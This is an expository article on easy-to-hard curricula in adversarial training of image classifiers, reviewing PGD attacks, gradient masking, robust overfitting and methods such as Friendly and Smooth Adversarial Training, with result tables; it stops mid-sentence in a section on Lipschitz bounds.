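# Easy-to-hard curricula in adversarial training: does leaving out or delaying hard examples make models smoother and more robust?

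## Adversarial training, hard examples and robust overfitting

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. During training, an algorithm alters each input as damagingly as it can within a fixed limit, and the classifier learns to give the altered version its correct label. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The method makes classifiers more resistant, but it lowers their accuracy on ordinary images, and they lose some of the resistance if training runs too long. Some proposed remedies start with easy examples and delay the hard ones, use milder versions of them, or leave them out. Researchers disagree about whether this makes models smoother and more robust, partly because different papers use "hard" and "smooth" to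 mean different things.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and an altered copy that looks the same to people but that the network mislabels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's error, and found that the same altered image could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

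In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation for why such tiny changes are enough. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × ε × m. For ε = 8/255 that is about 96m, whereas moving a single number across its entire range would change the score by only about m.

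The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack within the budget.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

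A classifier with K classes gives each class a score, z₁ to z_K, and picks the highest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the true class y. It is near zero when p_y is close to one and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. A simpler measure is the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the model's answer is correct.

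If a model gives three classes scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, the loss is 0.14 and the margin is 2. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the model's decisions unchanged, but the margin becomes 200, and in ordinary computer arithmetic the top probability rounds to 1 and the loss rounds to 0. The scale of the scores can therefore change the loss enormously without changing any decision, which matters a good deal for attacks.

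### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. For a finite training set it reads:

min_θ Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, δ is the perturbation and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the allowed δ that makes the loss on the image as high as possible. The outer minimization is training, which searches for weights that keep these worst-case losses low.

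Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats two operations:

δ′ = δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y))

new δ = max(min(δ′, ε), −ε)

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ ℓ shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign and moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The second line clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value already 7/255 above the original would move to 9/255 above it, and clipping brings it back to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per image, then updated the weights on the resulting images as if they were ordinary training data. A classical theorem on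 min-max problems justifies this weight update when the loss is differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The older attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. It needs much less computation than PGD, but when Mądry and colleagues trained networks with it at large ε, the networks had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD, the stronger attack, gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Both results are relevant to starting with easy examples, because a network may learn too little from a weak attack, and a strong attack can keep a small network from learning anything.

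### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. The figure therefore means little without the name of the attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

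Gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that arises because the attack's gradient is uninformative, can cause far larger errors. Multiplying the scores by 100, as in the example above, is enough to produce it. The loss is then flat at zero and the gradient vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though all the adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and concluded that seven depended on masking. They broke six completely and the seventh partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not depend on masking, which is a large part of why the field settled on that method.

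Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one;
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them;
- random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.

Passing this checklist does not prove that a defence is free of gradient obfuscation, though many later papers treated it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued this for defences that add random noise to the network, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might miss some cases.

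Researchers now usually test robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on the margin, divided by a difference between scores so that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

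Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One 2020 defence, with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, still classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the cross-entropy version of PGD but none under the margin version. Adversarial training held up much better, with the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, so a good result doesn't prove that a defence is robust. But a method tested only with PGD deserves some suspicion, especially if it changes the scale of the model's output scores.

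### Robust overfitting and early stopping

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as is practical, because accuracy on new data rarely suffers much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can make a model less robust on new data, an effect called robust overfitting. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust error, the share of test images that a model gets wrong under attack. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), at epoch 100, the robust error was 43.2% under 10-step PGD. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

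It was not a quirk of one dataset. Rice and colleagues found these robust test errors for budgets on the largest change per colour value:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

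Robust accuracy would be somewhat lower under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 53.42% on a CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues that had a reported robust accuracy of 58%.

The oldest remedy, early stopping, worked best. It means saving the model at intervals, measuring each saved copy on data outside the training set, and keeping the best one. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, judging copies by their error on adversarial examples. Choosing a copy by its test score would bias that score, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to make the choice. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, the copy chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best copy of the whole run. On their own, penalties on large weights and two popular ways of distorting training images did no better than early stopping. Gentler learning-rate schedules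 made the error curves smoother but left the same rise at the end, and wider networks lowered the error but still overfitted. Only extra images with machine-made labels, combined with early stopping, brought a clear further gain, reducing the error to 40.2%.

With early stopping, plain PGD training can also match some newer methods. TRADES, a 2019 variant that splits the loss into a part for clean accuracy and a part for robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4% and was regarded as a real advance over plain PGD training. Using the same architecture and the same 20-step PGD test, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain PGD training by picking the best saved copy of the model. Every curriculum should therefore be compared with an early-stopped run. If a new schedule beats the final epoch of an ordinary run by five points, stopping that run earlier may have given the same gain. The cause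 of the overfitting is less settled, and attempts to trace it to particular types of training example have given conflicting answers.

### Curriculum learning

The idea of ordering training examples by difficulty is older than adversarial training. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave it its name in machine learning and a formal definition. Every training example gets a weight between 0 and 1. Easy examples carry most of the weight at first. The weights of the others rise during training and never fall, until every example has weight 1 and the model trains on the full set. Bengio and colleagues thought this might speed up training and, where the loss has many local minima, as it does for neural networks, might also lead to a better minimum. They argued for the second benefit by analogy with a known optimisation technique that first minimises a heavily smoothed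 version of a problem and then gradually removes the smoothing. In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it trained only on squares, circles and equilateral triangles for the first half of the allowed training time.

By this definition, leaving hard examples out permanently is not a curriculum. Bengio and colleagues found that doing so hurt in one experiment and helped in another. A network trained only on simple shapes did poorly on the general ones. The hard shapes were legitimate cases that also appeared in the test. But in a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the hard points were noise, a linear classifier had 16.3% error when trained only on the points that the ideal boundary gets right, and 17.1% when trained on all of them.

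### Two meanings of "hard" and three of "smooth"

A hard example is a training input that models learn late or keep getting wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measure difficulty by counting how often a model misclassifies the input during training. An atypical photograph of a cat, or a cat labelled "dog", would score high. In other papers, difficulty refers to the strength of the attack. A stronger attack has more steps or a larger budget, and it can be applied to even the most typical cat photograph. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, cite curriculum learning as the motivation for a method that moves from mild perturbations to severe ones, but they train on every photograph from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues had already blurred this distinction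 by describing adversarial training as "hard example mining", by which they meant a search among perturbed copies of an image. An experiment on hard data points is therefore easily mistaken for evidence about strong attacks, or the reverse.

"Smooth" can mean three things. The first is that a model's outputs change slowly as the input changes, which Szegedy and colleagues found lacking when they called the mappings that networks learn "fairly discontinuous". The second is that the loss changes slowly as the weights change, so small changes to the trained weights do little harm. The third is that the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class switches, has a simple shape. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust boundary is more complicated than an ordinary one, because it must go around a small box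 about each data point and not just pass between the points. They illustrated this with a sketch rather than a measurement, though it fits their finding that robustness needs larger networks. If they are right, a model's outputs can become smoother near the data while its boundary becomes less simple.

Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and others hold that delaying, softening or leaving out hard cases makes models more robust, or equally robust with better clean accuracy. Others hold that models get most of their robustness from hard cases, so avoiding them defeats the purpose of adversarial training. Still others hold that the order of the cases affects how fast training reaches a solution but has little effect on which solution it finds.

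## The case for starting with weak attacks

At the start of training, a network's decision boundary is close to arbitrary. Ten steps of PGD can move a cat photograph far past it, into a region that should later be classified as "dog", and the weight update then trains the network to label that region "cat". Zhang and colleagues call this a cross-over mixture and argue that it can "kill" training. A weak attack moves images less far, so on this view training should start with a weak attack and strengthen it as the boundary forms. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built five methods on this idea, all of which keep every training photograph and change only the attack.

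### How strong attacks can stall training

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the mixture with a small network and photographs of birds and deer. They trained it on unaltered images, then added attacked copies and plotted the outputs of a late layer. The two classes overlapped heavily under 20-step PGD but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified an image. The plots show that strong attacks mix the classes inside a network, but they don't show that this mixing causes the damage to training.

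*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that for linear classifiers, setting all the weights to zero is optimal once the attack budget is large enough, so the model gives every image the same answer. The paper plots an example with one input number, x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θx becomes more negative. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can lower x only to 0.4, so a negative θ still helps. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can lower x to −0.2, and any nonzero θ has a higher worst-case loss than θ = 0. No ordering of attacks can fix this, because zero is the best weight at that budget. Starting with weak attacks can help only when a good solution exists and training fails to find it.

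*SAT* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2021) reports a collapse in training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, plain adversarial training produced a network that gave the same output for every digit, and its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.22%. At budgets of 0.35 and above, no combination of optimiser, learning rate and random seed prevented this. Better solutions existed, because three methods that began with weak attacks reached between 54% and 66% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget of 0.45. But the collapse isn't inevitable, since Liu and colleagues trained a different small network on MNIST with a constant budget of 0.4, and it kept about 80% accuracy under the most damaging attack they tried.

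Liu and colleagues also studied how training stalls in deep networks, which their theorem does not cover. During the first 2,000 weight updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller, the weights moved less and training error fell more slowly when the attack budget was larger. They point to "dead" units, which output zero for every input. An attacker cannot exploit dead units, so adversarial training favours them. If every unit in a layer dies, the network's output is constant and no gradient reaches the earlier layers.

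Plain adversarial training does not usually collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the case for starting with weak attacks there depends on early strong attacks doing lasting damage. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They replaced 10-step PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs of a 120-epoch run and changed nothing else. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout.

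### More PGD steps, lesson by lesson

The oldest of the five methods strengthens the attack by adding steps. Cai, Liu and Song (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, define PGD(k) as an attack with k steps of size ε/k. PGD(0) leaves the image alone and PGD(1) is FGSM. From one step upwards, every version can use the whole budget, so extra steps give a finer search and not a longer reach. Training proceeds in lessons:

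1. In lesson l, train on examples from PGD(l), starting with l = 0.
2. After each epoch, measure the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly under every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(l).
3. When this share has not improved for ten epochs, restore the best weights so far and begin lesson l + 1.
4. Finish after lesson K, which is 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN.

This basic version did not make networks more robust. One problem was that networks forgot earlier lessons. A ResNet-50 on SVHN had almost 100% accuracy under PGD(6) after lesson 7, but less than 10% during lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal shares of examples from PGD(0) up to PGD(l), which they call batch mixing. Networks also failed against attacks with more steps than they had trained on, so the team rounded every colour value to four bits before the network classified a test image.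 Four bits allow 16 levels, roughly 16/255 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift a value by at most one level.

With both additions, a DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10 reached 69.27% robust accuracy, compared with 46.18% for plain adversarial training. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood PGD with up to 100 steps, black-box attacks and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which optimizes a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was 90.36%, about five points lower than without adversarial training.

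A lead of 23 points would be remarkable, but the ablation makes it hard to credit the curriculum. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under the same set of attacks:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Batch mixing | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

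Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than plain adversarial training, and adding batch mixing left almost no robustness. Rounding is a well-known cause of gradient masking, because a rounded value doesn't respond to tiny changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Sitawarin and colleagues later found that the method has obfuscated gradients. The 69.27% is therefore weak evidence for starting with weak attacks.

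### Stopping the attack before it converges

The number of steps is a crude measure of strength, since the same ten steps may find nearly the worst perturbation for one image and fall well short for another. Wang and colleagues measure instead how much an attack still has to gain. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current perturbation δ. Their first-order stationary condition is

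c(δ) = ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ| − Σⱼ δⱼ gⱼ

where j runs over the colour values. If the loss were a straight-line function with slope g, the first term would be the largest rise that any perturbation within the budget could produce, and the second term would be the rise that δ has already produced. Their difference is never negative, and a smaller value means a more complete attack. Take an image with two colour values, a gradient of (3, −1) and, counting in units of 1/255, a budget of 8. At δ = (4, −4), c is 8 × 4 − (12 + 4) = 16. Two more steps of size 2 bring δ to (8, −8), and if the gradient hasn't changed, c is zero.

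In Dynamic Adversarial Training, Wang and colleagues run PGD on each image only until c falls to a threshold, which they lower from epoch to epoch:

cₜ = max(c_max − t · c_max / T′, 0)

Here t is the epoch and T′ is an epoch shortly before the end of training. When Sitawarin and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10, they started the threshold at 0.5 and reached zero at epoch 80, so it was 0.25 at epoch 40. After T′ the threshold is zero and PGD generally runs for its full number of steps.

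Wang and colleagues checked the measure on an eight-layer network by sorting attacked test images by c. Accuracy fell and loss rose steadily as c approached zero. They also found that c was much lower at epoch 10 of ordinary PGD training than at epochs 60 and 100, and took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. But c could also have been low because the loss was nearly flat. Every term in the formula contains the gradient, so c is small wherever the gradient is, whether or not the attack is strong. The FGSM experiment is better evidence because it compares the finished networks.

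### Stopping the attack soon after a mistake

Friendly Adversarial Training stops each attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. Zhang and colleagues reason that robust accuracy counts an image as wrong if any allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it, however narrowly, so training can use a perturbation that only just does so. Their algorithm checks the network's prediction before each PGD step. Once the prediction is wrong, the algorithm takes up to τ more steps and stops. If the prediction stays right, PGD runs for all K steps.

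In a made-up example, PGD attacks a model that tells cats from dogs, using a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and K = 10. The attack starts from an unaltered cat photograph with a margin of 3, and each step lowers the margin by 2 until the perturbation reaches the budget.

| Steps taken | Largest change | Margin | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
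| 2 | 4/255 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 6/255 | −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| 4 to 10 | 8/255 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.01 |

Ordinary PGD takes all ten steps, though clipping undoes every move from the fifth step on, and the network trains on an image with a loss of 5.01. With τ = 0, the friendly version stops after two steps, when the network classifies the image as "dog", and the training image has a loss of 1.31. With τ = 1, it takes one more step and the loss is 3.05.

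The two images have a similarly strong effect on the weights. With two classes, the size of the loss's slope with respect to the margin equals the probability the model gives the wrong class, which is 0.73 for the friendly image and 0.99 for the ordinary one. But the friendly image lies just beyond the boundary, so training on it shifts the boundary slightly, whereas the ordinary image lies deep in the region the model classifies as dog.

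Suppose the network improves until each step lowers the margin by only 0.5. At the limit of the budget, the margin is still 1, the network still answers "cat", and both algorithms return the same image. The attack therefore grows stronger as the network improves, without a schedule. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image rose during training and jumped each time they cut the learning rate. If the network misclassifies the unaltered photograph, however, the version with τ = 0 doesn't perturb it at all. A method meant to weaken early attacks therefore also weakens attacks on hard examples, for as long as they stay hard.

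Sitawarin and colleagues apply a similar rule in Smooth Adversarial Training, whose first version appeared in 2020, but they relax it over time. Their preferred measure of difficulty is a gap in probability:

ψ = (highest probability of any wrong class) − (probability of the true class)

ψ runs from −1, for a confident right answer, to 1, for a confident wrong one. PGD stops on an image once ψ exceeds a limit λ. In the cat example, ψ is 0.46 after two steps and 0.91 after three. With λ = 0 the attack stops after two steps, like the friendly version with τ = 0. With λ = 0.5 it takes a third step, and with λ = 1 it never stops early. In one schedule, λ rises from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70 of 100, so the last 30 epochs are ordinary adversarial training. This fits Bengio and colleagues' definition of a curriculum, which must end with the full task. Friendly training need not end with the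 full task, because images that the network gets wrong never receive the full attack.

Their second measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply an image's loss curves as the weights change. Here λ is the share of each batch that the attack may alter at a given step, starting with the images of lowest curvature. This version takes about 50% more computing time, even with approximations. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that low curvature doesn't guarantee an easy image, because curvature is low both for images the network gets confidently right and for those it gets confidently wrong.

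Zhang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using a large network, WideResNet-32-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic Adversarial Training | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, training budget 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
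| Friendly, training budget 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the usual budget, friendly training gained two points of clean accuracy and barely changed robust accuracy. Doubling the training budget erased the clean gain and added four points under PGD, but less than two under C&W. Dynamic Adversarial Training gained almost three points under PGD and only half a point under C&W, and it lost clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues took the first three rows from Wang and colleagues, and the figures for plain training match those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The comparison may therefore include other differences in how the networks were trained.

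The friendly attack also works with TRADES. On a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under 20-step PGD, while the friendly version had 86.60% and 55.98%. As with plain training, only clean accuracy improved when the budget was unchanged.

In tests on a ResNet-18 and a smaller network, clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off at around τ = 2. Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3. The gap between friendly and plain training widened as the training budget grew. On the ResNet-18, the robust accuracy of plain training dropped sharply once the budget passed about 15/255, while that of friendly training held up to larger budgets. Against C&W, however, both did badly at the largest budgets.

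### Growing the budget

Liu and colleagues leave the PGD algorithm alone and raise the budget over a warm-up period of D epochs. At epoch d, their two schedules are

ε_lin(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

ε_cos(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · ½(1 − cos(πd/D))

Both schedules clip the budget to between zero and the target. With ε_min = 0 and ε_max = 8/255, both give 4/255 halfway through the warm-up. A quarter of the way through, the linear schedule gives 2/255 and the cosine schedule about 1.2/255, so the cosine schedule starts more gently. If ε_max is above the target, the budget reaches the target early and stays there.

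In the cyclic version, Liu and colleagues split 200 epochs into three periods and reset the budget and the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. They saved a model at the end of each period and combined the three models' predictions. They tested the results with PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts (its two PGD variants and Square Attack). The table gives accuracies, converted from their error rates, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

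| Budget during training | Cyclic, with three models | Clean accuracy | Lowest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| Linear warm-up | No | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| Constant | Yes | 79.0% | 49.0% |
| Linear warm-up | Yes | 79.7% | 49.3% |

Gradually increasing the attack budget added 1.6 points of robust accuracy to a single model but only 0.3 to the cyclic version. With a constant budget, resetting the learning rate and combining three models added more than six points, so most of the cyclic method's gain does not come from weak attacks. On a VGG network, linear warm-up mainly raised clean accuracy, from 71.8% to 76.4% for a single model, and left the lowest robust accuracy almost unchanged.

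The clearest benefit was on MNIST. At a budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did, and cosine warm-up raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. For every schedule, the strongest attack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack is stronger than gradient-based ones. Still, warm-up improved accuracy under Square Attack too.

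### What remained under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare their own method with Dynamic Adversarial Training and plain adversarial training, all with early stopping. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The ResNet rows for CIFAR use a small 20-layer version, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR.

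| Dataset, network, budget | Plain | Dynamic | Smooth, probability gap | Smooth, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8/255 | 80.7 / 45.2 | 81.8 / 43.0 | 84.0 / 44.5 | 81.9 / 44.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 8/255 | 86.2 / 49.7 | 86.7 / 45.4 | 86.8 / 50.8 | 85.6 / 47.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, 8/255 | 51.8 / 21.9 | 54.7 / 20.9 | 57.9 / 22.9 | 56.6 / 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 8/255 | 60.8 / 24.5 | 54.7 / 20.4 | 63.0 / 24.6 | 61.3 / 25.4 |
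| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 24/255 | 41.7 / 15.2 | 31.2 / 14.4 | 52.6 / 12.2 | 49.9 / 13.4 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34, 16/255 | 49.1 / 28.0 | 66.2 / 30.3 | 72.2 / 31.3 | 69.1 / 35.5 |

On CIFAR, Dynamic Adversarial Training led plain training by almost three points under 20-step PGD, but later trailed it by more than four under AutoAttack, on a WideResNet of nearly the same size. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, and early stopping had also made plain training a better baseline. The method still beat plain training on Imagenette, and on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where its robust accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 85.5% for plain training.

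Sitawarin and colleagues left Curriculum Adversarial Training out of the table because its rounding step made a fair test difficult. They also didn't include Friendly Adversarial Training, and the figures given above for that method come from PGD and C&W attacks.

The probability version of Smooth Adversarial Training had higher clean accuracy than plain training in every reported comparison. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was within about a point of plain training's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Sitawarin and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so these differences could be noise. They rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which favors the probability version on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, where it gained 11 points of clean accuracy but lost three of robust accuracy. A user who cares mainly about attacks would prefer plain training there.

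On Imagenette at 16/255, both versions clearly improved clean and robust accuracy, and the curvature version gained 20 points of clean accuracy and more than seven of robust accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues expect larger gains on harder tasks. At small budgets, PGD rarely reaches the point where their rule would stop it, so their training hardly differs from plain adversarial training. Plain training also did worst for its budget on Imagenette, reaching only 49.1% clean accuracy on ten classes, compared with 63.7% on CIFAR-10 at the same 16/255. The gain on Imagenette looks like a smaller version of the one on MNIST, where plain training had failed altogether.

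## The case for leaving out or softening hard examples

Friendly Adversarial Training and similar methods weaken the attack, but they train on every image with its full label. Other researchers think some of the images are the problem. They argue that a network in adversarial training learns the typical images first, and can then lower its training loss further only by memorising the atypical ones. Memorising an image means fitting its label through details that don't carry over to new images, and they think this makes the network less robust elsewhere. They therefore drop the hard images, or soften their labels so that the network has less to memorise.

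### Ranking images by difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, which shares three authors with the earlier work on growing budgets, rank images by difficulty. They train a network with PGD and average each image's loss under attack over all epochs. An image's difficulty is the share of the training set with a lower average loss, counting ties as half, so it is close to 0 for the easiest image and close to 1 for the hardest. The easiest planes in CIFAR-10 look much alike, while the hardest are varied and untypical, and a few are ambiguous or mislabelled.

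The difficulty ranking of images hardly depends on the network. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a much larger WideResNet moved an image by three or four percentiles on average. The attack matters more. The ranking under PGD differed from the ranking on unaltered images by 17 percentiles on average. Difficulty is thus a property of the image, though it depends partly on the attack. Lee and colleagues measure difficulty by counting mistakes instead of averaging the loss. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.95 in Liu and colleagues' runs, so both groups mean much the same images by "hard".

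### Training on only the easy or only the hard images

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on different subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training at 8/255, the network trained on only the easiest images did not overfit in 200 epochs. A random subset produced the usual robust overfitting. With the hardest 10,000 images, robust test accuracy stayed close to chance, even after 600 epochs or with other optimisers and learning rates.

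Networks trained on the same hard images without an attack, or with the one-step FGSM attack, reached respectable accuracy when tested under the same conditions, and the easy subset's lead was much smaller. That lead grew as the team raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 8/255. The pattern was the same on SVHN at the team's usual budget for that dataset.

Real training uses all the images together, so the team also sorted the full training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss. The loss fell first on the easiest group. Late in training, it fell fastest on the hardest groups, while the robust test error rose. This timing fits the memorisation account, though the learning rate and other things also change late in training.

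One of their experiments counts against discarding hard images. They trained on the 10,000 easiest images, then on the 20,000 easiest, and so on up to all 50,000. Adding harder images improved robustness on test data, but only when training stopped early. Liu and colleagues conclude that hard images are worth keeping but need different treatment from easy ones.

### What the Gaussian theorem proves

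To explain the harm, Liu and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on artificial data. Each input is

x = y · r · η + noise

where the label y is +1 or −1, η is a direction of length one, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The number r sets how far the two classes lie apart, so a small r makes for hard examples. The data contain several groups with different values of r. The classifier trains on n examples from a single group, with far more input dimensions than examples, and faces a test drawn from all the groups. The attacker may move an input by a straight-line distance of ε. With high probability,

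robust accuracy = Σₖ pₖ · Φ(rₖ · g − ε)

Here pₖ is the share of test examples in group k, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The cosine of the angle between the classifier's learned direction and the true direction η is g. It increases with the training group's r, because noise obscures more of the signal when r is small.

Suppose the test examples all have r = 3, and that training on easy data gives g = 0.9 while training on hard data gives g = 0.6. Without an attack, accuracy is Φ(2.7) = 99.7% after easy training and Φ(1.8) = 96.4% after hard training, a gap of about three points. An attack with ε = 1 lowers these to Φ(1.7) = 95.5% and Φ(0.8) = 78.8%, a gap of almost 17 points. A corollary of the theorem shows that the gap always widens with ε, as long as the training data remain separable under the attack.

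This result is clean, but it gives only limited support for leaving out hard examples. Liu and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of this classifier ends in the same direction as ordinary training. The hard data therefore cause harm only through noise, and the attack only magnifies that harm at test time. The theorem also compares training on n easy examples with training on n hard ones, so it doesn't address whether someone training on CIFAR-10 should add hard images to the easy ones.

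For general networks, the paper bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. The lower bound increases with

γ = σ² + h² − C

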